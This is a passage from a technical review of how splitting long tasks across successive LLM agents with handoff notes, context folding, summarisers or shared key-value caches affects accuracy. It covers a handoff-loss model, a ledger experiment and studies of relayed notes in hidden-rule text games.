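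g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)).

For small failure rates, the log-loss g is almost equal to the rate. A 1% chance of failure gives a log-loss of 0.01, but a 50% chance gives 0.69.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The whole task succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. This product equals e^(−G), where G is the sum of the steps' log-losses. For example, three steps that each fail 10% of the time have log-losses of 0.105 each, which add up to 0.316, and e^(−0.316) is 0.729, the same as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. This generalises the p^t formula from Sinha and colleagues by letting the failure rate change as the context fills.

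The calculation assumes that steps fail independently at a given context length. In practice, failures cluster on hard problems, so a single agent will finish somewhat more tasks than the formula predicts.

Each handoff does an amount of harm h, in the same units, by replacing the full record with a note. If h is 0.02, each handoff multiplies the chance of success by e^(−0.02), or about 0.98. The term g separately accounts for the benefit of a shorter context.

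### When fresh agents overtake a single agent

The simplest case is one in which log-loss rises in a straight line, by λ for each token of context. Each step adds k tokens, and each note is s tokens long. Suppose a new agent takes over after every step. By step t, the single agent has accumulated k(t − 1) tokens from earlier steps, while a fresh agent has only the s-token note in their place. The single agent's extra log-loss at that step is therefore λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding this up from step 2 to step L, and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of dividing the task:

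(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h).

This is positive when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Anchan and Sen illustrate the rule with a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens and each note contains 300. They set λ at 0.000005 and h at 0.02, values they considered plausible. With these values, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while a single agent fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. The crossover point is 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002, or 21.5, so fresh agents do better from 22 transactions onwards.

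Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, however. If each agent handles m transactions, the cost of a handoff spread over them is h/m per transaction, and the text that builds up in the agent's context adds about λkm/2. In a long task, the total is lowest when m is about

√(2h/(λk)).

In the example this is √20, or about 4.5 transactions per agent. The table applies the theory to a ledger of 100 transactions.

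| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 100 (a single agent) | 0 | 0.002% |

With a better division, splitting the task also helps on shorter ledgers. On a ledger of 10 transactions, two agents with five each would succeed 85% of the time, compared with 84% for a single agent. The crossover at 22 transactions therefore applies only to agents that handle one transaction each, and shorter ledgers can still be worth dividing.

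If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, λ is zero and the advantage becomes −(L − 1)h. Every handoff is then a pure loss, however long the task. Tran and Kiela, and also Ao and colleagues, reached the same conclusion for an ideal single agent that makes full use of any context.

Failure rates can't rise forever, so a real curve may level off. In that case, we should compare h with all the errors that a fresh agent avoids over its whole stretch of work. In one of the paper's examples, the handoff loss h is 0.204 and a fresh agent can save at most 0.163 on a single step, so one-step agents never outperform a single agent. Two-step agents incur the same loss once but save on both steps, and they first overtake the single agent at 26 steps. A slight decline in accuracy can thus justify dividing a task if each agent works long enough for its savings to exceed the handoff loss.

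The length of the note involves a similar trade-off. A longer note should lose less information, which lowers h, but the next agent has to carry the extra text. For one-step agents, the best length is where one more token would reduce h by λ.

Handoffs also limit how reliable a divided system can be, even if its agents make no other mistakes. With h at 0.02, 99 handoffs alone reduce the chance of success to 14%. Over a million handoffs, h would have to be around 0.000001, which is why a system that solved a million-step puzzle passed on the puzzle's complete state instead of a summary.

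### The test on real ledgers

To test the theory, Anchan and Sen used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that can run in 16 GB of memory, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000, and the agent had to report the new balance after every transaction. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. For instance, a hold set money aside, and a release returned it three to twelve transactions later. The release gave only the hold's reference number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. Administrative memos padded each transaction to about 400 tokens.

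The single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, a new agent took over every five transactions, starting from a note with the balance, all open holds, and the reference numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The table shows how often each system got the final balance exactly right.

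| Transactions | Single agent | Fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The divided system did better at every length, though its lead at 20 transactions only just reached statistical significance. It still got 90% of the longest ledgers wrong. Not counting percentage fees, its agents failed on about 3.3% of transactions, enough to cause an error in most ledgers of that length.

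#### Why the single agent did so badly

The researchers counted a step as correct if it changed the balance by the right amount, even if the balance was already wrong. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens, 11% at 8,000 to 10,000, 29% at 20,000 to 25,000 and 71% above 36,000.

Context length was only one reason for this rise. Some transactions charged a fee as a percentage of the balance, so one mistake was likely to make every later fee wrong. The model also reasoned at greater length as its context grew, so some calls hit the limit of 512 generated tokens. Without the fees and the interrupted calls, the failure rate still rose from 2.1% to 60%. Part of the remaining rise probably came from the effect Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. The experiment doesn't separate this from the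 effect of length, but a fresh context reduces both.

#### What a handoff cost

To measure h, the researchers used another 100 ledgers. The model worked through twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that began with a note. With fees excluded, it failed on 5.2% of these steps when it continued and 2.0% when it started from the note, so on balance the handoff helped. The note cut the average context from about 6,200 tokens to 1,600.

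The researchers used the measured error curve to estimate how much improvement the shorter context should have produced. The actual improvement with the note was slightly smaller, which gave an h of 0.036. The 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero or several times the estimate. Shorter notes seemed to lose more than longer ones, with an h of 0.077 for notes averaging 137 tokens and 0.015 for notes averaging 255.

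These handoffs might lose so little because releases and reversals never referred back more than twelve transactions, and the instructions for the note specified exactly the details they could need. The designers knew the task in advance, as Jwalapuram and colleagues did with their team for the price tables. In open-ended research, h is likely to be higher.

#### How well the theory predicted the results

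The researchers used the theory, with the measured curve and h, to predict a crossover at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They then compared predicted and actual success on a score that left out fees and required every note to copy the balance correctly.

| Transactions | Single agent: predicted | Single agent: actual | Divided system: predicted | Divided system: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
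| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The close match for the single agent was expected, because the error curve came from the same runs. The calculated figures for the divided system are the better test, because the calculation didn't use that system's results, and they were within 9 percentage points of those results. However, they weren't strictly a forecast, because the researchers chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete.

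The experiment also did not test the crossover. The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, twice the predicted crossover, so the theory never predicted a win for the single agent. Assuming that dividing the task is always better would have led to the same predicted winners.

The budgets were also not fully matched. Both systems could generate up to 512 tokens per step, but the divided system wrote its notes on top of that. At 20 transactions it generated about 1,600 tokens per ledger, twice as many as the single agent, so some of its lead there could have come from the extra writing. At 100 transactions both generated about 10,000, because the single agent's reasoning had grown longer. The single agent also had to reread its whole conversation at each step, so on the longest ledgers it processed 2 million tokens of input, ten times as many as the divided system.

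#### What would change with a stronger model

A stronger model would probably have a much flatter error curve on this task, so the crossover would come later. Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. An agent that can run code could also keep the balance with a short program, so the ledger is more useful for studying errors than for showing how to do accounts.

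A simulation supports the same conclusion. In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) calculated how well plans for dividing a task would work, without running the agents that would carry them out. The divided plans' advantage in quality shrank from 0.302 to 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, as each agent's context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. This is weaker evidence than a run with real agents, because the simulator's rules determine how much quality an agent loses when it has to compress its context. The simulator's scores correlated well with real runs (0.816), but that figure came from only six models and fell to 0.421 when the researchers left one out.

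### Right answers in the wrong format

In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen found that context length had almost no effect on the same model's arithmetic. They gave it 100 word problems, each with six operations, and put up to about 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before the question. At the top of the prompt, they told the model to end with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and the number. The model attempted each problem twice at each length.

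| Context (tokens) | Wrong number | Required line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

At the longest length, 51 replies lacked the required line, but 47 of them gave the right number. A program looking for the line would have rejected those 47 answers, though a person would have accepted them.

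Whether dividing the task helps therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If only the number matters, the test detected no rise in errors with length, and handoffs bring no benefit. If the format matters too, errors start to rise at around 27,000 tokens. Assuming an h of 0.02, handing over after every step would then be worthwhile for tasks of at least 103 steps at 400 tokens per step, or at least 20 steps at 2,000 tokens per step, as when an agent reads web pages. Repeating the format instruction next to the question might solve the problem with less overhead than a second agent, though the researchers didn't try this.

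The pilot's steps didn't depend on each other, which probably helps explain why its curve was so much flatter than the ledger's. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, compared dependent and independent steps within one task. For each of 400 records, the small model Qwen3-8B had to copy a code, add two numbers and update a count of the records so far. With nothing added to the messages, it never got the count wrong. When irrelevant text preceded every record, it got the count wrong in all 20 runs, but handled the codes and sums about as well as before.

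A short reminder of the correct state before each record prevented this. None of the 20 runs with reminders had an error in the count, compared with 15 of 20 without them. The reminders worked even though the irrelevant text was still in the context. They were always accurate because the test program supplied them, whereas an agent's own notes can be wrong. When Serval put a wrong count into the history and gave no reminder, the model carried the error forward in every run.

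A single agent that kept its full context but wrote down the balance and open holds every five transactions might have achieved some of the divided system's gain, but the ledger experiment didn't test this.

### One agent that resets its own context

In Anchan and Sen's theory, dividing a task helps because it provides a fresh context. A single agent that clears its context and continues from its own summary therefore gets the same benefit, with the same penalty h.

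The simplest way to do this is to drop the oldest part of the conversation. On a running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. This works because the latest total is all the next step needs from earlier turns. On the ledger, an agent that could see only the last few transactions would lose the amount of an earlier hold that it still had to release.

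*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more selective method, context folding, for research and programming. The agent plans in a main thread. When it reaches a subtask that needs a lot of reading, it opens a branch and writes itself an instruction. It searches or explores the code there, then closes the branch with a message about the outcome. The program removes the branch's work from the context and leaves only the message. In one search for a research publication, folding four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

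Folding avoids one of the two losses in the usual planner-and-executor design. An executor normally receives only its assignment, but a branch starts with everything in the main thread. If the traveller in the airline example had mentioned a non-refundable ticket, the agent would still have that detail when it looked up the rules. Folding loses information only when the branch ends and its closing message replaces the work.

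The researchers compared designs using Seed-OSS-36B, which they trained by reinforcement learning. They gave the folding agent extra penalties for reading too much in the main thread or straying from a branch's subtask.

| Design | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,000 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
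| Full history, standard training | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary whenever the context is full, standard training | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, standard training | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, training with extra penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Before training, the folding agent did worse than the full-history agent. After the same standard training, the two were close. Most of folding's final lead on BrowseComp-Plus therefore came from training that taught the model when to branch and when to return. The trained agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls there as the full-history agent, so it may have gained from searching more as well as from its shorter context. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead of 0.6 points is three of the 500 tasks. Still, it is useful that the folding agent matched the full-history agent with a tenth of the context.

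Separate agents can still save time because they can work simultaneously, whereas a folding agent normally finishes one branch before it continues. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that ran branches in parallel. It read 110 web pages, compared with 80 for the sequential version, but scored about the same on BrowseComp-Plus, at 61.3%.

Resetting the context helps only if the agent has recorded what it needs. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens. An agent could save notes at any time, and when its context filled up, the program kept the notes and the most recent work. The small model Qwen3-8B, trained to take notes, improved from 58.6% with a single context to 66.9% with resets. Without training, it gained only 3 points.

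Describing the note-taking tool in the instructions wasn't enough to make larger models take useful notes. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note, so it had none to use after its context was reset. It scored 13.1%, mainly because most of its answers weren't in the required format. Correcting for this raised its score to 57.1%, about the same as the 56.7% it scored with the book in its context. GLM-5.3, another large model, rarely wrote notes that met the researchers' criteria. It scored 69.3% when it searched the books and reset its context, and 74.3% with the full text in its context, which cost nearly three times as much.

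## How much a summariser passes on

The data processing inequality limits how much information a note can contain, but a real note usually contains less, and how much less depends on the model that writes it. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University measured this with a simple system. One model, the summariser, condenses a long text, and a second model answers a question from the summary alone. They varied the size of both models to find out which model's size matters more.

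### Measuring what a summary keeps

One of their tests, LongHealth, uses the records of 20 fictional patients. Each record is between 5,000 and 7,000 words long. The summariser receives a record and a question, and extracts the relevant points without answering the question. To judge the summaries separately from the final answers, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the source and the summary.

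The summariser writes 20 summaries of each record. For each summary z, a model calculates p(z | x), the probability of writing z from its actual source x. It then calculates the probability of writing the same summary from each of the 20 records and takes the average, p̄(z). The estimate is the mean over all the summaries of

ln(p(z | x) / p̄(z)).

A vague summary such as "the patient received treatment in hospital" is about equally likely to come from any record, so the ratio p(z | x)/p̄(z) is near 1 and its logarithm is near 0. If a summary could only have come from its own record, p̄(z) is a twentieth of p(z | x), and the score is ln 20, about 3.0 nats or 4.3 bits. No summary can score higher, however detailed.

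The estimate therefore measures how well a summary identifies its source rather than how much useful detail it keeps. A summary containing only a patient's full name and date of birth might get the maximum score. The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 summarisers reached the maximum on LongHealth, and models with only 3 billion parameters reached it on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. The theorems about delegation instead used the information a note contains about the correct answer.

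The estimate is still a useful guide. In a test on web pages, summaries with higher mutual information made the correct answer easier for a model to predict, with a correlation of 0.84.

### A larger summariser or a larger answering model

Replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 summariser with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LongHealth by 60%. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama answering model with a 405-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by only 12% on LongHealth and about 1% on FinanceBench.

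This comparison favours the summariser, because 1.5 billion parameters is very small and 70 billion is already large. Accuracy also improved when the researchers replaced a 1-billion-parameter answering model with a larger one, then levelled off somewhere between 8 and 70 billion. The result therefore suggests that the summary limits the system once the answering model is reasonably capable. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that strong executors with a weak planner beat weak executors with a strong planner.

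Systems that worked from good summaries could score higher than a model that read the full text. On LongHealth, systems with summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did when it read the whole record. On FinanceBench, they reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy.

The larger Qwen model's summaries were also 4.6 times shorter than the smaller one's and contained 5.5 times as much information per token. Total information therefore rose by only about a fifth, and most of the gain in density came from using fewer words. The true rise may be larger, since the estimate has a maximum. Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length of the summaries but hardly affected accuracy or mutual information. In the ledger experiment, shorter notes seemed to lose more, perhaps because each note had to record a whole list of balances and holds, while these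 summaries only had to support one answer.

He and colleagues estimate that the larger model needed only 1.3% more computation than the smaller one because it wrote so much less. However, their estimate is based on the tokens a model writes. Reading a record of several thousand words also takes computation, and this grows with the size of the model. Larger models also don't always write less; larger Llama models, for example, wrote longer summaries of chat histories.

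The summariser's model family mattered even more than its size, with Qwen summarisers doing better than Llama ones. Answering models did no better with a summariser from their own family.

#### How the summaries went wrong

Of the errors caused by the summariser, 36.3% came from summaries with a wrong answer, 33.3% from summaries with no answer, and 30.4% from summaries that left out part of what was needed. One summary dated a patient's heart disease to October 1995, the date of a different diagnosis, although the record gave the year as 1989. In another case, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The record mentioned her brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bones, but the summary named only the brain tumour and the lymph nodes and reduced the rest to "multiple metastases".

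An answering model might respond to the vague phrase "multiple metastases" by requesting more detail, but a precise wrong date gives it no sign of an error. Both summaries name the patient and give specific medical details, so they would probably have high mutual information despite being wrong or incomplete.

He and colleagues also let the answering model send follow-up questions to the summariser. A second round increased the mutual information, but a third did not.

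### Cost and quality in a research system

The researchers then built a system much like Anthropic's research system, which ran eight web searches for each task and used small summarisers to write extracts of up to 2,000 tokens. When GPT-4o planned and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models summarised, the reports scored 2.3% higher than when GPT-4o read the search results directly, at 28.1% of the cost. With 3-billion-parameter summarisers, the system kept 99% of the score at 26% of the cost.

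These costs cover only the fees for GPT-4o, not the computers that ran the summarisers or a search fee of $0.12 per task. The score covers a report's comprehensiveness, depth and readability, and how well it follows its instructions, but not whether its claims are true. A report that had lost the condition about the doctor's letter could therefore score just as well. The test used only 20 tasks, with five runs of each.

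Larger planners consistently improved the reports, unlike the largest answering models in the earlier tests. Planning eight searches and combining the results is probably harder than finding one answer in a summary. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and don't reason before answering, though a first test with Qwen-3 reasoning models showed similar trends.

### Passing a running summary along a chain

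In that research system, the summarisers don't have access to each other's work, which is a problem when one passage shows why another matters. Suppose the question is which river runs through the birthplace of a company's founder. If the chapter on the founder's childhood doesn't mention the company, a summariser that reads only that chapter may leave out the town.

*Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from Google and Penn State University, has the agents read in turn instead. The program splits a document into chunks. The first worker reads the first chunk and the question, and writes a summary of the evidence. Each later worker receives the next chunk, the question and the summary so far, and writes a new summary covering both. A manager then answers from the last summary alone. The founder's name can thus reach the worker who reads about the childhood, but only if every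 summary in between includes it.

The table gives results for PaLM 2, a Google model with a context window of 8,000 tokens, on multi-hop questions (MuSiQue) and questions about whole books and film scripts (NarrativeQA). The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Design | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|
| Document cut off at the window limit | 26.9 | 12.0 |
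| Passages chosen by a search tool | 33.8 | 14.2 |
| Separate workers and a manager | 29.4 | 17.0 |
| Chain without a manager | 26.8 | 20.8 |
| Chain with a manager | 37.1 | 25.3 |

The chain beat separate workers on both tests, so passing the summary along helped. Removing the manager lowered the MuSiQue score by more than 10 points, even though the last worker already had all the evidence that reached the end of the chain. Giving the manager every worker's summary also lowered the scores, because the summaries conflicted.

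A single run of the chain often missed a right answer that another run found. Picking the best of five runs for each MuSiQue question would have raised the score from 37.1 to 55.7, or to 60.2 if the workers read the chunks in random orders.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the chain with Claude 3 Opus, which could read 200,000 tokens at once. On books that fitted into its window, Opus scored 7.2 with the full text and 24.4 as a chain of agents reading 8,000 tokens each. But Opus scored 6.1 when it read a short selection of passages, so a long context can't fully explain the 7.2. Scoring by word matching penalises long-winded answers, which may explain part of the gap.

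Later studies have varied the design. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026) chooses the reading order with a Chow–Liu tree, a statistical method that links the most closely related items. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) returns to separate workers and deliberately ignores links between segments, which keeps each worker's task simple but would work badly for the question about the river. Models have also become much better at reading whole books. In the *MEMENTO* tests, GLM-5.3 did better with a whole book in its context than with searches and notes. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that a chain would beat a single current model on a document that fits in its context window.

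### Passing on internal state instead of text

Some researchers have tried to avoid summaries by passing on a model's internal state. As a model reads, it calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token at each layer. It stores them in a key-value cache, which it uses whenever it writes another token. If a program gives this cache to a second copy of the same model, the copy can continue as though it had read the text itself.

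Models represent text differently, so one can't use another's cache directly. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache and merge it into another's. Both models read the same question, and the second one answers. With Qwen3-0.6B as the answering model and three different partners, average accuracy on four tests was 9.6 to 11.9 points higher than with Qwen3-0.6B alone, and 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the partner sent a message in text. In one pairing, an exchange took 445 milliseconds with caches and 1,596 with text, because merging the caches took 90 milliseconds and writing the message took 1,312.

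Much of this gain came from the training. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Qwen3-0.6B scored 39.2% alone, 45.8% after ordinary training on the same data, and 50.6% when the network merged its cache with that of an identical copy. Using a different model's cache instead of the copy's raised the score only to 52.6%.

LatentMAS, the system in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), needs no training because all its agents run on the same model. An agent reasons by feeding the output of its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. On average, chains of these agents were 14.6% more accurate than a single model and 2.8% more accurate than chains that used text. They were about four times as fast as the text chains and wrote 70.8% fewer tokens. The table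 shows one typical result, for Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens written | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 53.0% | 2,098 | 476 seconds |
| Chain using text | 75.0% | 4,260 | 1,923 seconds |
| Chain using caches | 75.3% | 1,555 | 928 seconds |

In these tests, nearly all the improvement in accuracy came with the text chain, and caches mainly saved time. A whole cache also includes all of the sender's context, so the next agent doesn't start with a short context. The tests used short questions, so they don't show how much this matters.

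#### Whether the next agent uses the contents

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what LatentMAS passes on by giving the last agent a cache from a different question. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on the medical questions and didn't change on school mathematics. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 14.7 points. The agent thus benefited from having a well-formed cache, but gained little from earlier agents' work on the question.

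The result was very different when only the sender knew the facts. The researchers gave the sender four invented pairs of names and code words, then asked the receiver which name went with a given word. The receiver was right every time with the correct cache, but only 24% of the time with a cache of irrelevant pairs, which is about the rate of guessing. Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer in the same test, though its designers had trained it for cases where both models see the input.

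In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed a cache between two copies of Qwen3-4B and erased parts of it to test how much the receiver needs. When the receiver could also see the question, keeping 10 of the 288 parts lowered its accuracy on school mathematics only from 91.7% to 88.3%. When it couldn't, accuracy was still low with 150 parts. A receiver probably also needs less from a text summary when it can see the question, so giving an executor the traveller's original message should reduce how much the planner's assignment has to contain.

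They also trained a translator between different models that works when the receiver hasn't seen the question. On school mathematics, receivers scored 82 to 91% with caches and 19 to 57% with text messages. In another test, two agents each read a document before a third received the question. With one pair of models, the third agent answered 56.0% of questions exactly right using the first two agents' caches, and 35.9% when it read all the documents itself. The third agent had all the information when it read the documents, so the caches' advantage probably came from training the translator on this task.

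#### What these methods require

Passing a cache requires access to the internals of both models. Developers who run open models have this access, but those who use a commercial model over the internet normally don't. LatentMAS also needs models with layers of the same shape, while the translation methods need new training for each pair of models. Chen and colleagues add that caches take up much more memory than text, so passing on a long context takes a lot of memory.

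If an executor's text note leaves out the date on the doctor's letter, a developer can find the omission by comparing the note with the web page. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches without text could improve privacy, but it also makes mistakes harder to trace because people can't read a cache.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text version of its reasoning. They checked this text by hand for 100 mathematics problems. It was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. The text is therefore useful for finding mistakes, but the agent produces it separately from the state it passes on, so a correct text doesn't prove that the next agent received the same reasoning.

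## Relaying notes about hidden rules

In He and colleagues' tests, each patient's record already contained the answer, and a good summary only had to pick it out. An agent partway through a long job may have to write its note before it has worked out the answer. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures what this kind of handoff loses. In the study, agents play small games with hidden rules, and each leaves a short note for the next agent. Liu knows the rules and can therefore check what each note gets right.

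### Small worlds with known rules

The study uses 56 text games, called worlds. An agent reads a screen of text, replies with up to five short actions and sees what changes. Nobody tells it what the goal is. Each attempt, called a life, ends when the agent runs out of moves, reaches the goal or triggers a rule that stops the game. A row of five marks on the screen shows progress, and the score of a life is the highest mark reached, from 0 to 5.

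In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent must set the dials according to whether two of the lamps are off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one other move beforehand. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. Four completions light all the marks. None of these rules appear on the screen, so the agent sees only that lamps change and lives end, and must infer why.

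Each world comes with a designer's note that gives all its rules in at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest of the six models in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note, compared with 0.6% without it. A 300-character note can therefore contain everything a player needs, although several designer's notes that covered every rule failed at first and had to be reworded.

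Each world also has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives always use different versions. Copying the winning moves from one version to another works at most 5% of the time, so a useful note has to include a rule, not just a list of moves.

### Four ways to pass on experience

Liu compared four sequences of eight lives. The sequences used the same versions of each world in the same order, but differed in what each player knew about earlier lives.

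| Sequence | What the player has | What the writer of the note has |
|---|---|---|
| M (memory) | One agent keeps its whole history | No note |
| F (full record) | A new agent each life, with the screens and actions of all earlier lives | No note |
| C (note from the record) | A new agent each life, with a 300-character note | The previous note, its own life and the record of all earlier lives |
| R (relay) | A new agent each life, with a 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |

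Each letter also stands for the average score over lives 5 to 8, when the agents have had time to learn. The handoff loss is M − R, and it splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

F and C cancel out, so the three differences always add up to M − R. M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since both players have the same record but only one had the experience it describes. F − C is the loss from compressing the record once, to 300 characters. C − R is the loss from compressing repeatedly, since the notes are the same length but the writer in C can see all the evidence, while the writer in R relies mostly on the previous note.

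### What the relay lost

All six models learned less in the relay than with memory.

| Model | No information | Relay (R) | Memory (M) | Designer's note | Share of learning lost | Remembered lives that match eight relayed ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
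| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share lost is the handoff loss divided by what memory adds to the score of an agent with no information. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is 0.64/2.45, or 26%. For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents finished with about the same score as a single agent had after four lives. The chain learned more slowly, but its scores were still rising at the eighth life.

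The loss depended on how hard a world was for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it could solve with memory within two lives. It lost 0.62 on the 20 that took three or four lives, and 1.01 on the 23 that took longer or were never solved. Weaker models lost little on the hardest worlds because they learned little there even with memory, so they had less to pass on. Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder tasks instead of removing it.

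#### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

To find where the loss came from, Liu ran all four sequences with three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24 with memory, 4.29 with the full record, 3.47 with notes written from the record and 1.65 in the relay. Its total loss, from memory to relay, was 2.59 marks.

| Model | Total loss (M − R) | Changing the agent (M − F) | Compressing once (F − C) | Compressing repeatedly (C − R) |
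|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent made no clear difference for two of the models, but Astra did slightly better with a fresh agent. The record leaves out the earlier agents' reasoning, so a fresh agent may be less likely to stick with earlier wrong guesses.

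Notes written from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for Terra. Astra's figure is slightly inflated because the gain from changing the agent makes the total loss smaller. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of the two compression losses combined for Astra, 69% for Sol and 47% for Terra.

The choice of worlds probably also exaggerates the effect. Most models had only three relay sequences per world, so some of the largest losses will have been bad luck, and new runs would tend to do better regardless of the notes. The results on more worlds are a better guide. On all 56 worlds, notes from the full record raised Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost. On 29 worlds, Astra recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks it had lost. Repeated compression still seems to cause most of the loss for these two models, the strongest tested.

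#### Longer notes and different instructions

Longer notes also helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's relay score rose from 1.65 with 300 characters to 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, then stayed about the same with 3,000. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions, so it partly replaces the record.

This also limits the case for writing notes from the full record. In these worlds, access to the record helped Sol a great deal when notes were limited to 300 characters, but not at all when the limit was 1,500. Raising the limit left Sol's score at 3.47 when the writer had the record, slightly below the 3.83 of an ordinary relay with the longer notes.

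Different instructions made little difference. Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, compared with 1.65 for the plain request. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57 with 300 characters. With 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95, below the plain request at that length. Liu also asked for 1,500-character notes that recorded which rules the writer had verified and what it couldn't explain. These scored 3.49, again below the plain request at the same length.

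### Why the notes leave rules out

Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has worked out. If a rule takes several lives to see, the early writers have only scattered observations and don't know which matter. So they leave most of them out, and later agents can't compare those observations with their own.

Suppose an agent in the world with the dials presses the second button while one lamp is blinking, and nothing happens. It might write that the second button does nothing. A more useful note would record the states of the lamps and the positions of the dials, because several such notes would show that the lamps and dials have to match. But the agent has no reason to pick these details over everything else on the screen.

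An observation that is uninformative by itself can become essential when combined with a later one. Suppose two agents each see a different fair coin, X₁ and X₂, and the question Y is whether both show the same face. The odds are still even after the first coin, so I(Y; X₁) = 0, but both coins together settle the question, so I(Y; X₁, X₂) = 1 bit. If the first agent's note includes only what already bears on the answer, it will omit the first coin, and the second agent will have to guess.

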